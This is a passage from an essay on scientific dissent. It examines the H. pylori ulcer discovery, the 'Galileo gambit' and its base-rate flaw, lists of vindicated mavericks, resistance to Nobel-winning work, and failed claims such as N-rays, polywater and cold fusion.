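The publication counts undercut this example because they show that there was hardly anyone left for Palmer to turn away. Radomski and colleagues add that the story was never very plausible, since more people can check a result that everybody reads. They doubt that another real example will be easy to find, because some scientists usually keep defending a good theory that others reject, and the field stays divided. They count Mendel's genetics and continental drift among the rare exceptions, but don't think a widely shared misleading result was the main cause in either case. The models may still describe something that could happen, but without a clear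 real case they are a weak basis for advising scientists to communicate less.

Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson, that information about stains did not spread well enough. That does not quite fit either, because Palmer cited the paper that contained the warning. He used the other stain anyway, and apparently no one objected.

### From Warren's biopsy to the *Lancet*

In June 1979 Warren was examining a routine biopsy from a badly inflamed stomach at Royal Perth Hospital when he noticed a thin blue line along the surface. At high magnification, he thought it consisted of bacteria. Warren (2005) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, that his colleagues could not see the bacteria until he applied a silver stain. They then challenged him to find more cases, and he eventually found the bacteria in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined.

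The doctors who treated patients were harder to convince. They asked why nobody had described these bacteria before, and Warren had no answer at the time. Several people had described them, but few doctors knew of their reports. In 1975 two researchers in England, Steer and Colin-Jones, reported bacteria alongside stomach ulcers, but they failed to grow the bacteria and mistook them for another species.

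Poor preservation also made the bacteria easy to miss. The stomach lining starts to digest itself soon after death or removal, and before flexible endoscopes became common, pathologists rarely saw fresh samples. When Warren went back to stomachs that surgeons had removed, he found the bacteria only along the cut edge, where the preservative had acted quickly. Even there, they were mixed with round, degenerating forms that made them look like contamination.

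Marshall arrived in 1981 needing a research project. He did not like the one he was offered, so his superiors sent him to Warren, who remembers him as the first person to show any interest. In 1982 they took biopsies from 100 consecutive patients who had come for an endoscopy. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, a philosopher's study of the case (Thagard, 1997), separate departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, and nobody could match a patient's records until the statistician had all the data.

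The team also tried to grow the bacteria. If nothing had appeared after two days, which is long enough for most bacteria, laboratory staff threw out the culture. This happened 34 times, according to the physician Kimball Atwood's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy* in Science-Based Medicine. The 35th culture stayed in the incubator over the five-day Easter holiday, and colonies of an unknown species appeared.

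The results surprised Marshall and Warren. The bacteria had no connection with any symptom except bad breath and burping, but they were present in nearly everyone with gastritis, 18 of the 22 patients with stomach ulcers and all 13 with duodenal ulcers. Even if two-thirds of the 100 patients carried the bacterium, 13 picked at random would all carry it only about once in 200 tries. Marshall and Warren had compared the bacteria with many symptoms and diseases, so one striking match could still have been luck. But a second study, at Fremantle Hospital, again linked the infection to gastritis and stomach ulcers.

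The *Lancet* published separate letters from Marshall and Warren in 1983. They submitted a full paper in 1984, and by Warren's account the editors wanted to publish it but could not find a reviewer who believed it. Martin Skirrow, an English microbiologist who had chaired a conference where Marshall spoke, had his own laboratory repeat the work, got similar results and told the journal. The journal then published the paper unaltered. Its conclusion was more cautious than most later accounts. Marshall and Warren wrote that their study could not prove cause and effect, but that they believed the bacterium was involved in gastritis and "probably" in ulcers.

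### Marshall's experiment on himself

The main objection was that the bacteria might settle in tissue that was already inflamed. To answer it, Marshall had to infect a healthy stomach. His attempts to infect animals had failed, and it would have been unethical to infect other people, so in mid-1984 he infected himself. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, his technician scraped the contents of two petri dishes into beef broth, and Marshall drank it.

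An endoscopy beforehand found no bacteria in Marshall's stomach, and he had taken the strain from a patient with gastritis whom he had already treated successfully. The dose was about a billion bacteria, according to the slides from his lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website. He felt vaguely ill from the third day and was vomiting from the fifth, with no acid in the vomit. A biopsy on the eighth day showed gastritis. Thagard dates the second endoscopy to the tenth day, and reports that Marshall started an antibiotic on the fourteenth and lost his symptoms within 24 hours.

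The experiment showed that the bacterium can infect and inflame a healthy stomach. This largely met Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease, which require passing the microbe from a sick subject to a healthy one who then develops the same illness. The experiment had only one subject and no control, but the biopsies before and after make coincidence unlikely.

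Marshall never developed an ulcer, so his experiment did not show that the bacterium causes them. He was ill for only two weeks, which was too short to show that the infection causes lasting gastritis. A New Zealand researcher named Morris later provided some evidence that it does when he infected himself and took years to clear the infection.

Popular accounts often misreport Marshall's gastritis as an ulcer. *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000), a profile in a medical ethics journal, states that Marshall documented "the formation of his stomach ulcers". Discover makes the same mistake in its headline, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

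### The treatment trials

Doctors had good reason to believe that acid caused ulcers. Atwood notes that drugs which neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. If an infection was the underlying cause, clearing it with a short course of antibiotics should keep the ulcers from returning, which the acid hypothesis gave no reason to expect.

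In a small pilot study in 1983, Marshall found that ulcers returned much less often after treatment with bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacterium, than after the acid-suppressing drug cimetidine. Between 1985 and 1987 he and his colleagues ran a larger trial in Perth with 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to bismuth or cimetidine, and to either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo.

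The antibiotic did little by itself because the bacteria soon became resistant to it. With bismuth, it cleared the infection in 20 of 27 patients. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients without detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still had them. This is good evidence, but the comparison is between patients who lost the infection and patients who kept it, rather than between the groups that Marshall's team had created at random, so other differences between the patients could account for some of the gap. Atwood reports a similar healing rate, roughly 92%, for acid-reducing drugs, so faster healing was not the main reason to switch.

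The stronger evidence came from relapse rates. Several later trials, including one that David Graham's group published in 1992, found that clearing the infection cured ulcers and prevented most of them from returning. Thagard adds that some researchers who set out to refute Marshall instead confirmed his results.

Warren found a similar pattern in the Perth biopsies. He graded the inflammation in each from 0 to 36. Infected stomachs usually scored above 20, and most scored below 20 after treatment cleared the bacteria. In patients who stayed infected, the inflammation hardly changed over seven years.

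### Acceptance

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference to settle the question. A panel of 14 people with no public position on it heard 22 speakers, some of them sceptical, and concluded that ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori* need antibiotics. In the same year, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified *H. pylori* as a cause of stomach cancer, the first bacterium it had listed as a human carcinogen. Marshall won the Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research, in 1995, and he and Warren shared the Nobel Prize in 2005.

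This fully vindicated their central claim. The older research still had value, since acid contributes to ulcers and suppressing it helps them heal. About half the world's population carries the bacterium, and most carriers never get an ulcer. Some painkillers also cause ulcers. Warren's one remaining complaint in 2005 was that doctors still did not think the gastritis itself was worth treating.

### Whether the profession ostracised them

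In the popular version, the medical profession mocked Marshall and Warren until Marshall forced it to take them seriously by drinking the bacteria. Kao wrote that doctors "widely ridiculed" the discovery. *Publish or perish*, an essay on scientific publishing, claims that "Nobody believed them" and presents the self-experiment as Marshall's way of persuading everyone.

Warren and Marshall did meet some resistance. Warren worked for two years without finding an interested clinician, the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting, and the *Lancet* had trouble finding reviewers. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist who was sceptical at the time, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot", and Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

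The dates don't fit the story well. The *Lancet* published the first letters about a year after the first successful culture. In 1983 Marshall presented the results in Brussels at a conference on a related group of bacteria, and researchers from several countries were keen to follow them up. Skirrow and a colleague had grown the bacterium in England by September 1983, well before Marshall drank it. By 1989 researchers were publishing more than 100 papers a year on the subject. Australia's national medical research council and the drug company Pfizer both helped pay for the trial that began in 1985.

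Microbiologists accepted the idea much more quickly than gastroenterologists, who had spent their careers treating ulcers as an acid problem. But the gastroenterologists' doubts were reasonable. Thagard, who admires Marshall, calls the evidence in the mid-1980s "meager" and says that even interested specialists were annoyed when Marshall pressed the claim at conferences before anyone had tested it in trials.

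Atwood called the ostracism story a myth in the title of a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer*. In a later post for Science-Based Medicine, he argues that technical limits, rather than stubbornness, delayed the discovery. Researchers first needed flexible endoscopes to collect fresh tissue, and then methods for culturing bacteria that need low oxygen and take several days to grow. Nobody had cultured any *Helicobacter* species until 1968, when researchers grew one from mice. He also argues that the profession was not closed to the idea of new infections, since doctors accepted bacterial causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and toxic shock syndrome in roughly the same period.

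Atwood is largely right about Marshall and Warren after 1983. He is less convincing about the decades before, because Freedberg and Barron had seen the bacteria in 1940 with a stain that any pathology department could have used.

Patients waited much longer for the new treatment than researchers took to accept the theory. As late as 1996, according to Thagard, many physicians were still prescribing antacids, and some patients had to tell their doctors about antibiotics. Defenders of the popular story can point to this delay, which did real harm, but it is poor evidence of hostility to the theory. Thagard attributes it largely to doctors who did not read reports of trials and learned about new treatments from newsletters and drug companies. The antibiotics were cheap generics, so no company stood to gain much by promoting them, although Thagard found no sign that the makers of the acid drugs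 fought the new theory.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, could more fairly be called ostracised. In 1958 he concluded that an infection causes ulcers and began treating patients with a mixture of antimicrobial drugs and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve the mixture, and a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas in 1968. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

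Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but that his case was weak. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacterium, and he relied on testimonials from his own patients, as sellers of useless cures do. His records do not show how most patients fared, and the account of his life comes from sympathetic biographers. Regulators therefore had good reason not to approve the drug. But in 1967 Lykoudis asked the health minister for a trial in a state hospital, in which professors of medicine would give 50 patients his drug and 50 the standard treatment. He wrote that he could understand their refusal to approve the drug, but not their refusal to test it. The authorities turned down the trial, although it was small and would have exposed him if he was wrong.

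## The argument from vindicated dissenters and the lists behind it

Promoters of rejected theories often compare themselves to Wegener, to Marshall and above all to Galileo. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) treats the comparison as a red flag and calls it the "Galileo gambit". As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts at first rejected most of the great discoverers.
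2. Experts now reject this dissenter.
3. Therefore this dissenter has probably made a great discovery, and people should believe it.

Galileo and Columbus are the usual examples in this argument, but they fit it badly. Many astronomers did disagree with Galileo, and Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, explained much of what Galileo had seen through his telescope. But the Catholic Church, not the astronomers, put him on trial and made him recant. Columbus was wrong. Scholars correctly told him that Asia lay too far to the west for his ships to reach, and he survived only because a continent that neither he nor they knew about was in the way.

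### Why the conclusion does not follow

The first premise is about the share of great discoverers whom experts rejected. The conclusion depends on the share of rejected people who are great discoverers, which can be tiny even if the first share is high. Science or Not quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who made this point in 1979 by writing that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". A shorter version by the writer Michael Shermer, "heresy does not equal correctness", appears in *The Galileo Gambit* (2005), a blog post about alternative medicine.

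Some invented figures show how far apart the two shares can be. Suppose people make 10,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are great discoveries and 9,900 are wrong. Experts reject 60 of the discoveries and 95% of the wrong claims (9,405). Most of the great discoverers then faced rejection, which fits the first premise, but only 60 of the 9,465 rejected claims, or about 0.6%, are discoveries.

A claim had a 1% chance of being a discovery before the experts judged it, and a 0.6% chance after they rejected it. Rejection is therefore evidence against a claim in this example, even though the experts rejected most of the discoveries. It would count in a claim's favour only if experts rejected right claims more often than wrong ones, which would make them worse than chance at judging claims.

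Rejection is even less informative for dissenters. A dissent contradicts a consensus by definition, so experts reject nearly all dissents at first, right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a dissenter who points out that experts reject their claim adds almost no evidence for it.

### Stove's Columbus argument

In 1987 the Australian philosopher David Stove, writing in the magazine Commentary, attacked a broader version of this reasoning, which he called the "Columbus argument". The argument is that people have nearly always been hostile to innovators, yet every improvement in human life began with an innovator, so we ought to welcome innovators. Stove, a conservative who cared mainly about politics and morals, blamed the argument for much of what he disliked about the twentieth century.

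His first reply is that every change for the worse also began with an innovator. If bad innovations have been at least as common as good ones, the past gives us as much reason to discourage innovators as to encourage them. He thought the argument fooled people because its users choose their examples selectively, mentioning Copernicus and Socrates but never Robespierre, or the inventors of the "countless insane theories" that once had a following in astronomy, geology or biology.

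This defeats the Columbus argument as Stove states it. It does not show that encouraging and discouraging innovators are equally sensible, because good and bad innovations can differ in how long they last. Edward Rosenow's theory of ulcers probably led doctors to remove some patients' teeth and tonsils, but it died out, whereas doctors still use Marshall and Warren's theory to cure people. In science, one lasting success can outweigh many failures, as long as somebody tests the failures and drops them. Political innovations are harder to test and much harder to undo, so Stove's reply is stronger in politics.

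Stove then makes a much bolder claim, that bad innovations have always been far more numerous than good ones and "always must be so". He asks the reader to imagine repairing a television without understanding how it works. Because the set is so complex, he puts the odds at a million to one that any change will make it worse. For societies, which are more complex still, he raises the odds to "billions-to-one". He applies the same reasoning to new beliefs in physics and chemistry, which he considers intellectual structures of comparable size. He accepts that a heretic or an amateur might be right, but thinks it would be "extremely irrational" to believe so in any given case.

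Stove's claim that wrong heresies far outnumber right ones is plausible, but he did not measure the ratio. His figure of a million to one is a guess about televisions that he applies to physics. Taken literally, it would mean that physics has had about a million wrong heresies for each right one. That is conceivable if every letter from an amateur counts as a heresy, but hard to believe if only the claims of working researchers count, because there have not been enough researchers.

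The analogy also fits some dissenters much better than others. Stove's imaginary repairman knows nothing about televisions, but Warren was a pathologist examining biopsies as part of his job, and Arthur Holmes was a professional geologist. Stove says that television repairmen exist, although society repairmen do not. If so, the analogy is a reason to distrust amateurs but gives little reason to distrust specialists who disagree with other specialists.

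Stove also undermines his "always" by making an exception for less advanced sciences, where he says the odds against an innovator are lower. In sociology and anthropology, which he calls "festering slums", he thinks almost any innovation would be an improvement. He offers no evidence for this either. If the odds can range from a million to one against a dissenter to better than even, anyone using them has to decide first how advanced the field is. It is unclear how advanced Stove would have considered the geology of 1912 or the ulcer research of 1982, and a layperson is in a poor position to judge.

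### Mill's case for hearing dissent

Stove names John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) as the modern source of the Columbus argument. He has a point, since Mill uses Socrates and Jesus as examples of great men whom respectable people put to death. But Mill's main argument is a different and much better one against silencing opinions, whether by law or by social pressure. He wrote that if everyone in the world except one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. Mill called silencing an opinion "robbing the human race", because the loss falls on everyone who might have heard it, including people not yet born.

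Mill gives several reasons not to suppress an opinion. It may be true, and those who suppress it assume they cannot be mistaken. Or it may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Wegener's theory, for example, correctly held that continents move but explained their movement with forces that were far too weak.

Mill's most interesting reason applies when the opinion is entirely false. People who never hear a serious challenge to a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice. They forget the grounds for it and in the end may hardly know what it means. His example was Newton's physics, which people could be so sure of only because anyone was free to question it. In science, he added, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as an Earth-centred universe. Someone who cannot explain why the alternative fails does not really understand the accepted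 theory.

The ulcer case supports him. Marshall's critics were wrong, but the bacterial theory is far better established because he and others had to answer them. The supposed ten-to-one ratio of bacteria to human cells shows that an error can last for decades when hardly anyone challenges it.

None of this depends on dissenters often being right. Mill's point about false opinions would stand even if every dissenter in history had been wrong, so Stove's claim that bad innovators greatly outnumber good ones doesn't refute it. Stove doesn't discuss this point. He says that Mill's argument could hardly have deceived a ten-year-old, and suggests that Mill wrote the essay because respectable people had dropped him over his relationship with Harriet Taylor.

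Mill's argument has limits that modern dissenters often overlook. *On Liberty* is about coercion, and a journal that declines a paper has not silenced its author, who can publish it elsewhere. Mill also does not work out how much of other people's time a dissenter can claim. Stove mentions the letters that physicists receive from amateurs, beginning "I do not have a science degree, but". Answering all of them properly would leave a physicist little time for physics. Hearing a false opinion also becomes less useful with repetition. A good objection makes a theory's supporters find better evidence the first time they hear it, but by the hundredth time it mostly wastes their time.

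So Mill gives a good reason to let dissenters speak and to answer their best arguments. He gives no reason to believe them.

### A check of ten mavericks

Lists of scientists who suffered for being right remain popular. The StarTalk podcast episode *Told You So! with Matt Kaplan* features a science correspondent for *The Economist* who has written a book of such cases. At the other extreme, *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physics blog post from the University of Richmond, claims that "to a truly excellent approximation, this never happens". Its author names Wegener as about the only modern example that might count, but admits to knowing almost nothing about that history.

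In the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs under that name, went through the first ten entries on Bill Beatty's widely shared list of ridiculed and vindicated mavericks. The entries are in alphabetical order, with one small exception.

| Scientist | Idea | What Alexander found | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius | Dissolved salts form charged particles | His examiners were doubtful, but leading chemists were enthusiastic | No |
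| Hannes Alfvén | Electrically charged gas matters as much as gravity in space | Others ignored his ideas for 30 years | Yes |
| John Baird | Television | His first audience was amazed, and doubts ended within a year | No |
| Robert Bakker | Warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor at Yale | No |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | The transistor | Beatty had already withdrawn part of the story | No |
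| J Harlen Bretz | A giant flood shaped part of Washington State | The story is basically right | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | Some dying stars must collapse | One famous astronomer attacked him, but others supported him | Half |
| Ernst Chladni | Meteorites come from space | Scientists scorned the idea for only a few years | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson | The structure of DNA | Their superior told them to stop because he favoured a rival team | No |
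| Christian Doppler | Motion changes the colour of light | Short biographies mention no long opposition | No |

Two of the ten entries fit the pattern and two half fit, and Alexander concluded that only about a third of these scientists matched it. Most of the others faced doubt for a short time, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority. He put the average wait for recognition at perhaps ten years and said it was very rarely as long as thirty. These figures seem to be impressions rather than calculations.

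Bretz is the best case of the ten. In 1923 he proposed that an enormous flood had carved the Scablands, a bare, deeply channelled landscape in eastern Washington. Geologists of the time insisted on explaining landscapes by slow processes and distrusted explanations that relied on sudden catastrophes. Bretz also had trouble explaining where so much water came from. Geologists now trace it to a huge glacial lake in Montana whose ice dam burst repeatedly. Beatty dates Bretz's vindication to the 1950s. The Geological Society of America gave Bretz its highest award in 1979, when he was in his nineties and, by his own account, had outlived his opponents.

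Chandrasekhar's case is harder to classify. In the early 1930s he calculated that a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, cannot exceed a certain mass without collapsing. In 1935 Arthur Eddington, one of the best-known astronomers in the world, attacked the result. Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli privately sided with Chandrasekhar but didn't say so publicly, to avoid offending Eddington. Chandrasekhar still became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1944 and won the Royal Astronomical Society's Gold Medal in 1953.

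Beatty and Alexander describe this as a dispute over a theory of black holes. Peter Donis, a commenter on the post, corrected them, pointing out that Eddington was attacking the mass limit, which he disliked because it implied that something like a black hole could form. Donis would therefore give the example no points. That seems too harsh, since Chandrasekhar was right about the mass limit and Eddington did attack it. But opposition from one powerful scientist is not a consensus, particularly when physicists as eminent as Bohr and Pauli privately disagreed with him.

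Arrhenius is the example on the list that most clearly fails, because the people who rejected him were a few examiners at one university. As a student he argued that salts dissolved in water form electrically charged particles, now called ions. The professors who examined his thesis were unimpressed, and Beatty reports that he barely received his degree. So Arrhenius sent the work to the leading chemists in Europe, and one of them, Wilhelm Ostwald, travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. About ten years after the thesis Arrhenius was a professor, and about ten years after that he won a Nobel Prize.

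### How far to trust the check

Beatty published a reply, and Alexander linked to it and responded, but his post still gives the share as about a third. Beatty acknowledges in the list itself that Crick and Watson were "not ridiculed" and says the same of Bardeen and Brattain. He seems to have been collecting obstacles of every kind, including bosses who told people to work on something else. Such a collection is reasonable, but it offers little evidence of how scientists treat ideas that contradict a consensus.

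Alexander's check also has weaknesses. He relied largely on Wikipedia and short online biographies, which might easily leave out an old quarrel. His verdict on Doppler is shaky too. Beatty says physicists resisted Doppler's idea as applied to light until 1868, when William Huggins observed the effect in the spectra of stars. Alexander replies partly with an experiment in which someone played a trumpet on a moving train, but that tested the effect for sound.

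Ten entries is also a very small sample. Choosing them alphabetically was probably fair, because a surname has little to do with how colleagues treat someone. But even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Alexander also judged the cases alone, soon after changing his mind about the subject. He says he used to share lists like this one and now debunks them, and he admits he might be choosing his experts to suit his opinions.

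The check cannot show how often dissenters are right, however carefully someone repeats it, because Beatty listed only people he thought had been vindicated. It does weaken the first premise of the Galileo gambit, which even the gambit's critics often accept.

Other lists have similar problems. Quartz published one with 20 cases, though it acknowledged in the introduction that rejected ideas usually turn out to be wrong. Some of the cases are strong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. The head of his group suggested that he read a textbook, and Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, campaigned against him for the rest of his life. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

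Quartz's list has separate entries for continental drift and plate tectonics, so it counts one revolution in geology twice. It includes Rosalind Franklin, although Quartz acknowledges that nobody rejected her idea, only her share of the credit. It also includes Freud, although most of his specific theories never gained experimental support. Quartz says that Shechtman received his prize alone because Pauling had died by then, even though Pauling had been his fiercest opponent.

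Lists of the opposite kind are rare. One is the web page *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists*. It collects beliefs held by eminent scientists after 1900 that most of their contemporaries thought badly misguided and that never caught on.

### Resistance to Nobel-winning work

Scientists do not always welcome new ideas. In 1961 the American sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by scientists to scientific discovery" in *Science*. He complained that scholars had closely studied religious and ideological resistance to science but had neglected resistance from scientists themselves. He pointed out that the record of resistance is awkward for scientists because they value open-mindedness so highly. He traced the resistance partly to the theories they already hold and partly to social causes such as seniority and specialisation. In *resistance to scientific discovery*,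 a letter to the Spanish researcher Juan Miguel Campanario, Lederberg (2004) counted 173 citations of Barber's paper.

Campanario had been collecting cases for years when he published *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009). He searched the autobiographies, interviews and Nobel lectures of science laureates for accounts of resistance to the work that later won them the prize. He found 19 laureates who described scepticism from other scientists and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees.

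In some of these cases, a discovery really did conflict with what experts believed. Thomas Cech discovered that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can act as an enzyme. His use of the word "enzyme" outraged biochemists, and all three referees of a paper he sent to *Nature* objected to it. When David Lee, Douglas Osheroff and Robert Richardson reported that a rare form of helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, a referee replied that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". In 1980, Mario Capecchi applied for a grant to test a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers turned him down because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He tested the method anyway, and when he applied again in 1984 their report began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

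Other cases look more like ordinary bad luck with journals. In 1937 *Nature* returned Hans Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy, because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. The editor offered to keep the paper until there was room, but Krebs sent it to another journal, which printed it within two months. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper as too "physical", and when a different journal published it, many people requested copies. Murray Gell-Mann had to argue with referees about his physics and also give up the phrase "curious particles".

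Campanario grants that some rejections were justified. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the effect whose explanation later won him the Nobel Prize in Physics. Frank Macfarlane Burnet's paper on antibodies was rejected for lack of experimental support, so he collected more data. Still, Campanario regards most of his cases as genuine resistance. If he means resistance to the idea itself, he overstates it, because in several cases the editors only thought the work was dull or unsuitable for their journal.

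He also warns that his sample is not systematic and does not represent all laureates. His cases involve at most 43 people, and more than 500 had won a science Nobel by then, so he documented resistance for about one laureate in twelve. The true share must be higher, since many laureates never wrote about their rejections. But he has no comparison group. Leading journals reject a large share of submissions, including many correct papers and many worthless ones, so a rejection does very little to distinguish the two.

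Neglect is even harder to interpret than rejection. Allan Cormack's two papers on the mathematics behind the CT scanner, published in 1963 and 1964, had received only seven citations by 1973. Hardly anyone was building scanners yet, so it may just be that few people needed the result. Historians also disagree about the 34 years of silence after Mendel's paper. Some regard it as a tragic oversight, while others think it looks like neglect only because we know what came later (Mueller-Wille, 2018).

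Campanario's and Alexander's findings are compatible because they looked for different things. Campanario counted any obstacle that a laureate remembered, even one that lasted a few weeks. Alexander looked for people whom a whole field had shut out for years. Obstacles like those Campanario counted are common and long exclusion is unusual, at least among the scientists who end up on such lists. The Galileo gambit depends on conflating the two. Its users can easily show that experts once turned a great scientist away, and then they speak as if the experts had persecuted him for a lifetime.

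Baruch Blumberg's experience shows why referees sometimes reject a correct result. He had linked a protein in the blood, the Australia antigen, to viral hepatitis, a discovery that later won him a Nobel Prize. Referees initially rejected a long paper on the subject because he was proposing another "candidate virus" when there were already many. Blumberg himself acknowledged that many earlier reports had claimed to identify the cause of hepatitis. The referees were in effect using a base rate, which was low because so many people before him had been wrong.

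## Dissenters who were wrong

The referees who doubted Baruch Blumberg could compare his virus with many earlier candidates that had failed. Most people who judge a dissenter can't make that kind of comparison, because they have heard of Wegener and Marshall but not of the scientists who made equally bold claims and were wrong. Historians have documented a few famous failures well. A few collections of failed claims come closer to a count, although none is complete.

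### N-rays

In spring 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, reported a new kind of radiation and named it after the city. *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, explains that many scientists expected such discoveries because Wilhelm Röntgen had found X-rays only eight years earlier. Blondlot's claim therefore became a dissent only when other laboratories looked for the rays and failed to find them.

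Blondlot's evidence for N-rays was that they made a small electric spark, or a screen coated with phosphorescent paint, look very slightly brighter. Many scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the effect too. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 confirming papers in less than a year. Supporters reported that the rays passed through metal but not water, and that frogs and the human brain gave them off. When other physicists saw nothing, his side replied that their eyes were not sensitive enough.

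The American physicist Robert Wood, one of those who had seen nothing, visited Nancy in 1904 and described his tests in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. An aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter located its bright lines with a strip of phosphorescent paint. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter still found the lines in the same places. Wood then asked three times which way the prism was facing, and each answer was wrong. A steel file was supposed to emit rays that made a dim clock face easier to see, but it worked just as well when Wood replaced it with a piece of wood.

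These tests needed no new equipment, because Wood only had to keep the observers from knowing what they were supposed to see. His letter appeared about a year and a half after Blondlot's first report. Within months almost nobody believed in N-rays, though Blondlot went on studying them for years.

### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in Kostroma, Russia, condensed water vapour in a hair-thin glass tube. A few weeks later the liquid had separated into two parts, and the lower one was denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who ran a leading institute in Moscow, took over the research. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), his team found that the new liquid froze at −40°C and boiled at about 200°C. Deryagin decided it was the most stable form of water.

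Chemists in the West hardly noticed the work until a British group repeated it. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American expert on identifying chemicals by the light they absorb, reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. He and his colleagues proposed that the water molecules had joined into a honeycomb, and called the result polywater.

Sceptics reasonably objected that if polywater were really more stable, any ordinary water that touched it should turn into polywater. But nobody could settle the question by ordinary chemical analysis because there was so little polywater. Time's *Science* column estimated that all the polywater in the world's laboratories would hardly fill a vodka glass.

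Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that his polywater samples were full of sodium, potassium and other impurities. When he aimed a laser at one, it burned and turned brown, which pure water cannot do. He then played handball, wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt and found that the sweat's spectrum matched polywater's. *Science* published this in January 1971, less than two years after Lippincott's paper. Deryagin held out longer, insisting that the strange properties remained after purification. According to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973), he gave in when his own group detected silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples. This was about ten years after Fedyakin's first result.

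Sweat probably explains only some of the samples. London South Bank University, on its website about water, calls it a very unlikely explanation of the original experiments and notes that some samples contained only silica, the main ingredient of glass and quartz. The British group had suggested in its first paper that silicates from the tube were responsible, but doubted this because Deryagin had used quartz tubes, and chemists then believed that quartz did not noticeably dissolve in water.

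### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, published that December, reports that they claimed to have produced about four watts of heat for each watt of electricity and detected neutrons, a sign of nuclear reactions.

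Cold fusion contradicted the consensus among physicists that atomic nuclei repel each other so strongly that only extreme conditions, such as the heat inside stars, could force them together at a useful rate. Palladium does not obviously help. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, notes that deuterium atoms in palladium are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in an ordinary deuterium molecule. Even in those molecules, fusion is so rare that a quantity of deuterium as heavy as the Sun would produce about one reaction a year.

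Hundreds of laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. These failures were not decisive, because supporters could say that the palladium was from the wrong batch or that the current had not run for long enough. Measuring radiation was a better test, because when two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either a neutron or a nucleus of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Fusion that generated one watt of heat would produce about a trillion of these particles every second. A US Department of Energy panel found that neutron levels in some experiments were about a trillion times too low to explain the heat reported in others. Fleischmann and Pons attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process, which would explain the missing neutrons but contradict even more of nuclear physics.

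The panel also found that 13 of the 18 experiments it examined showed no excess heat. The positive results had a possible chemical explanation. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and most positive results came from open cells, where researchers assumed that both gases escaped. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, the heat released would look like excess heat.

A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989, less than eight months after the press conference announcing cold fusion, that the evidence for it was "not persuasive". The panel's co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, insisted on adding that nobody could yet rule out every claim. The panel opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. In 2004 the department asked 18 scientists to review the evidence again. Only one found it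 conclusive, but nearly all thought that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals.

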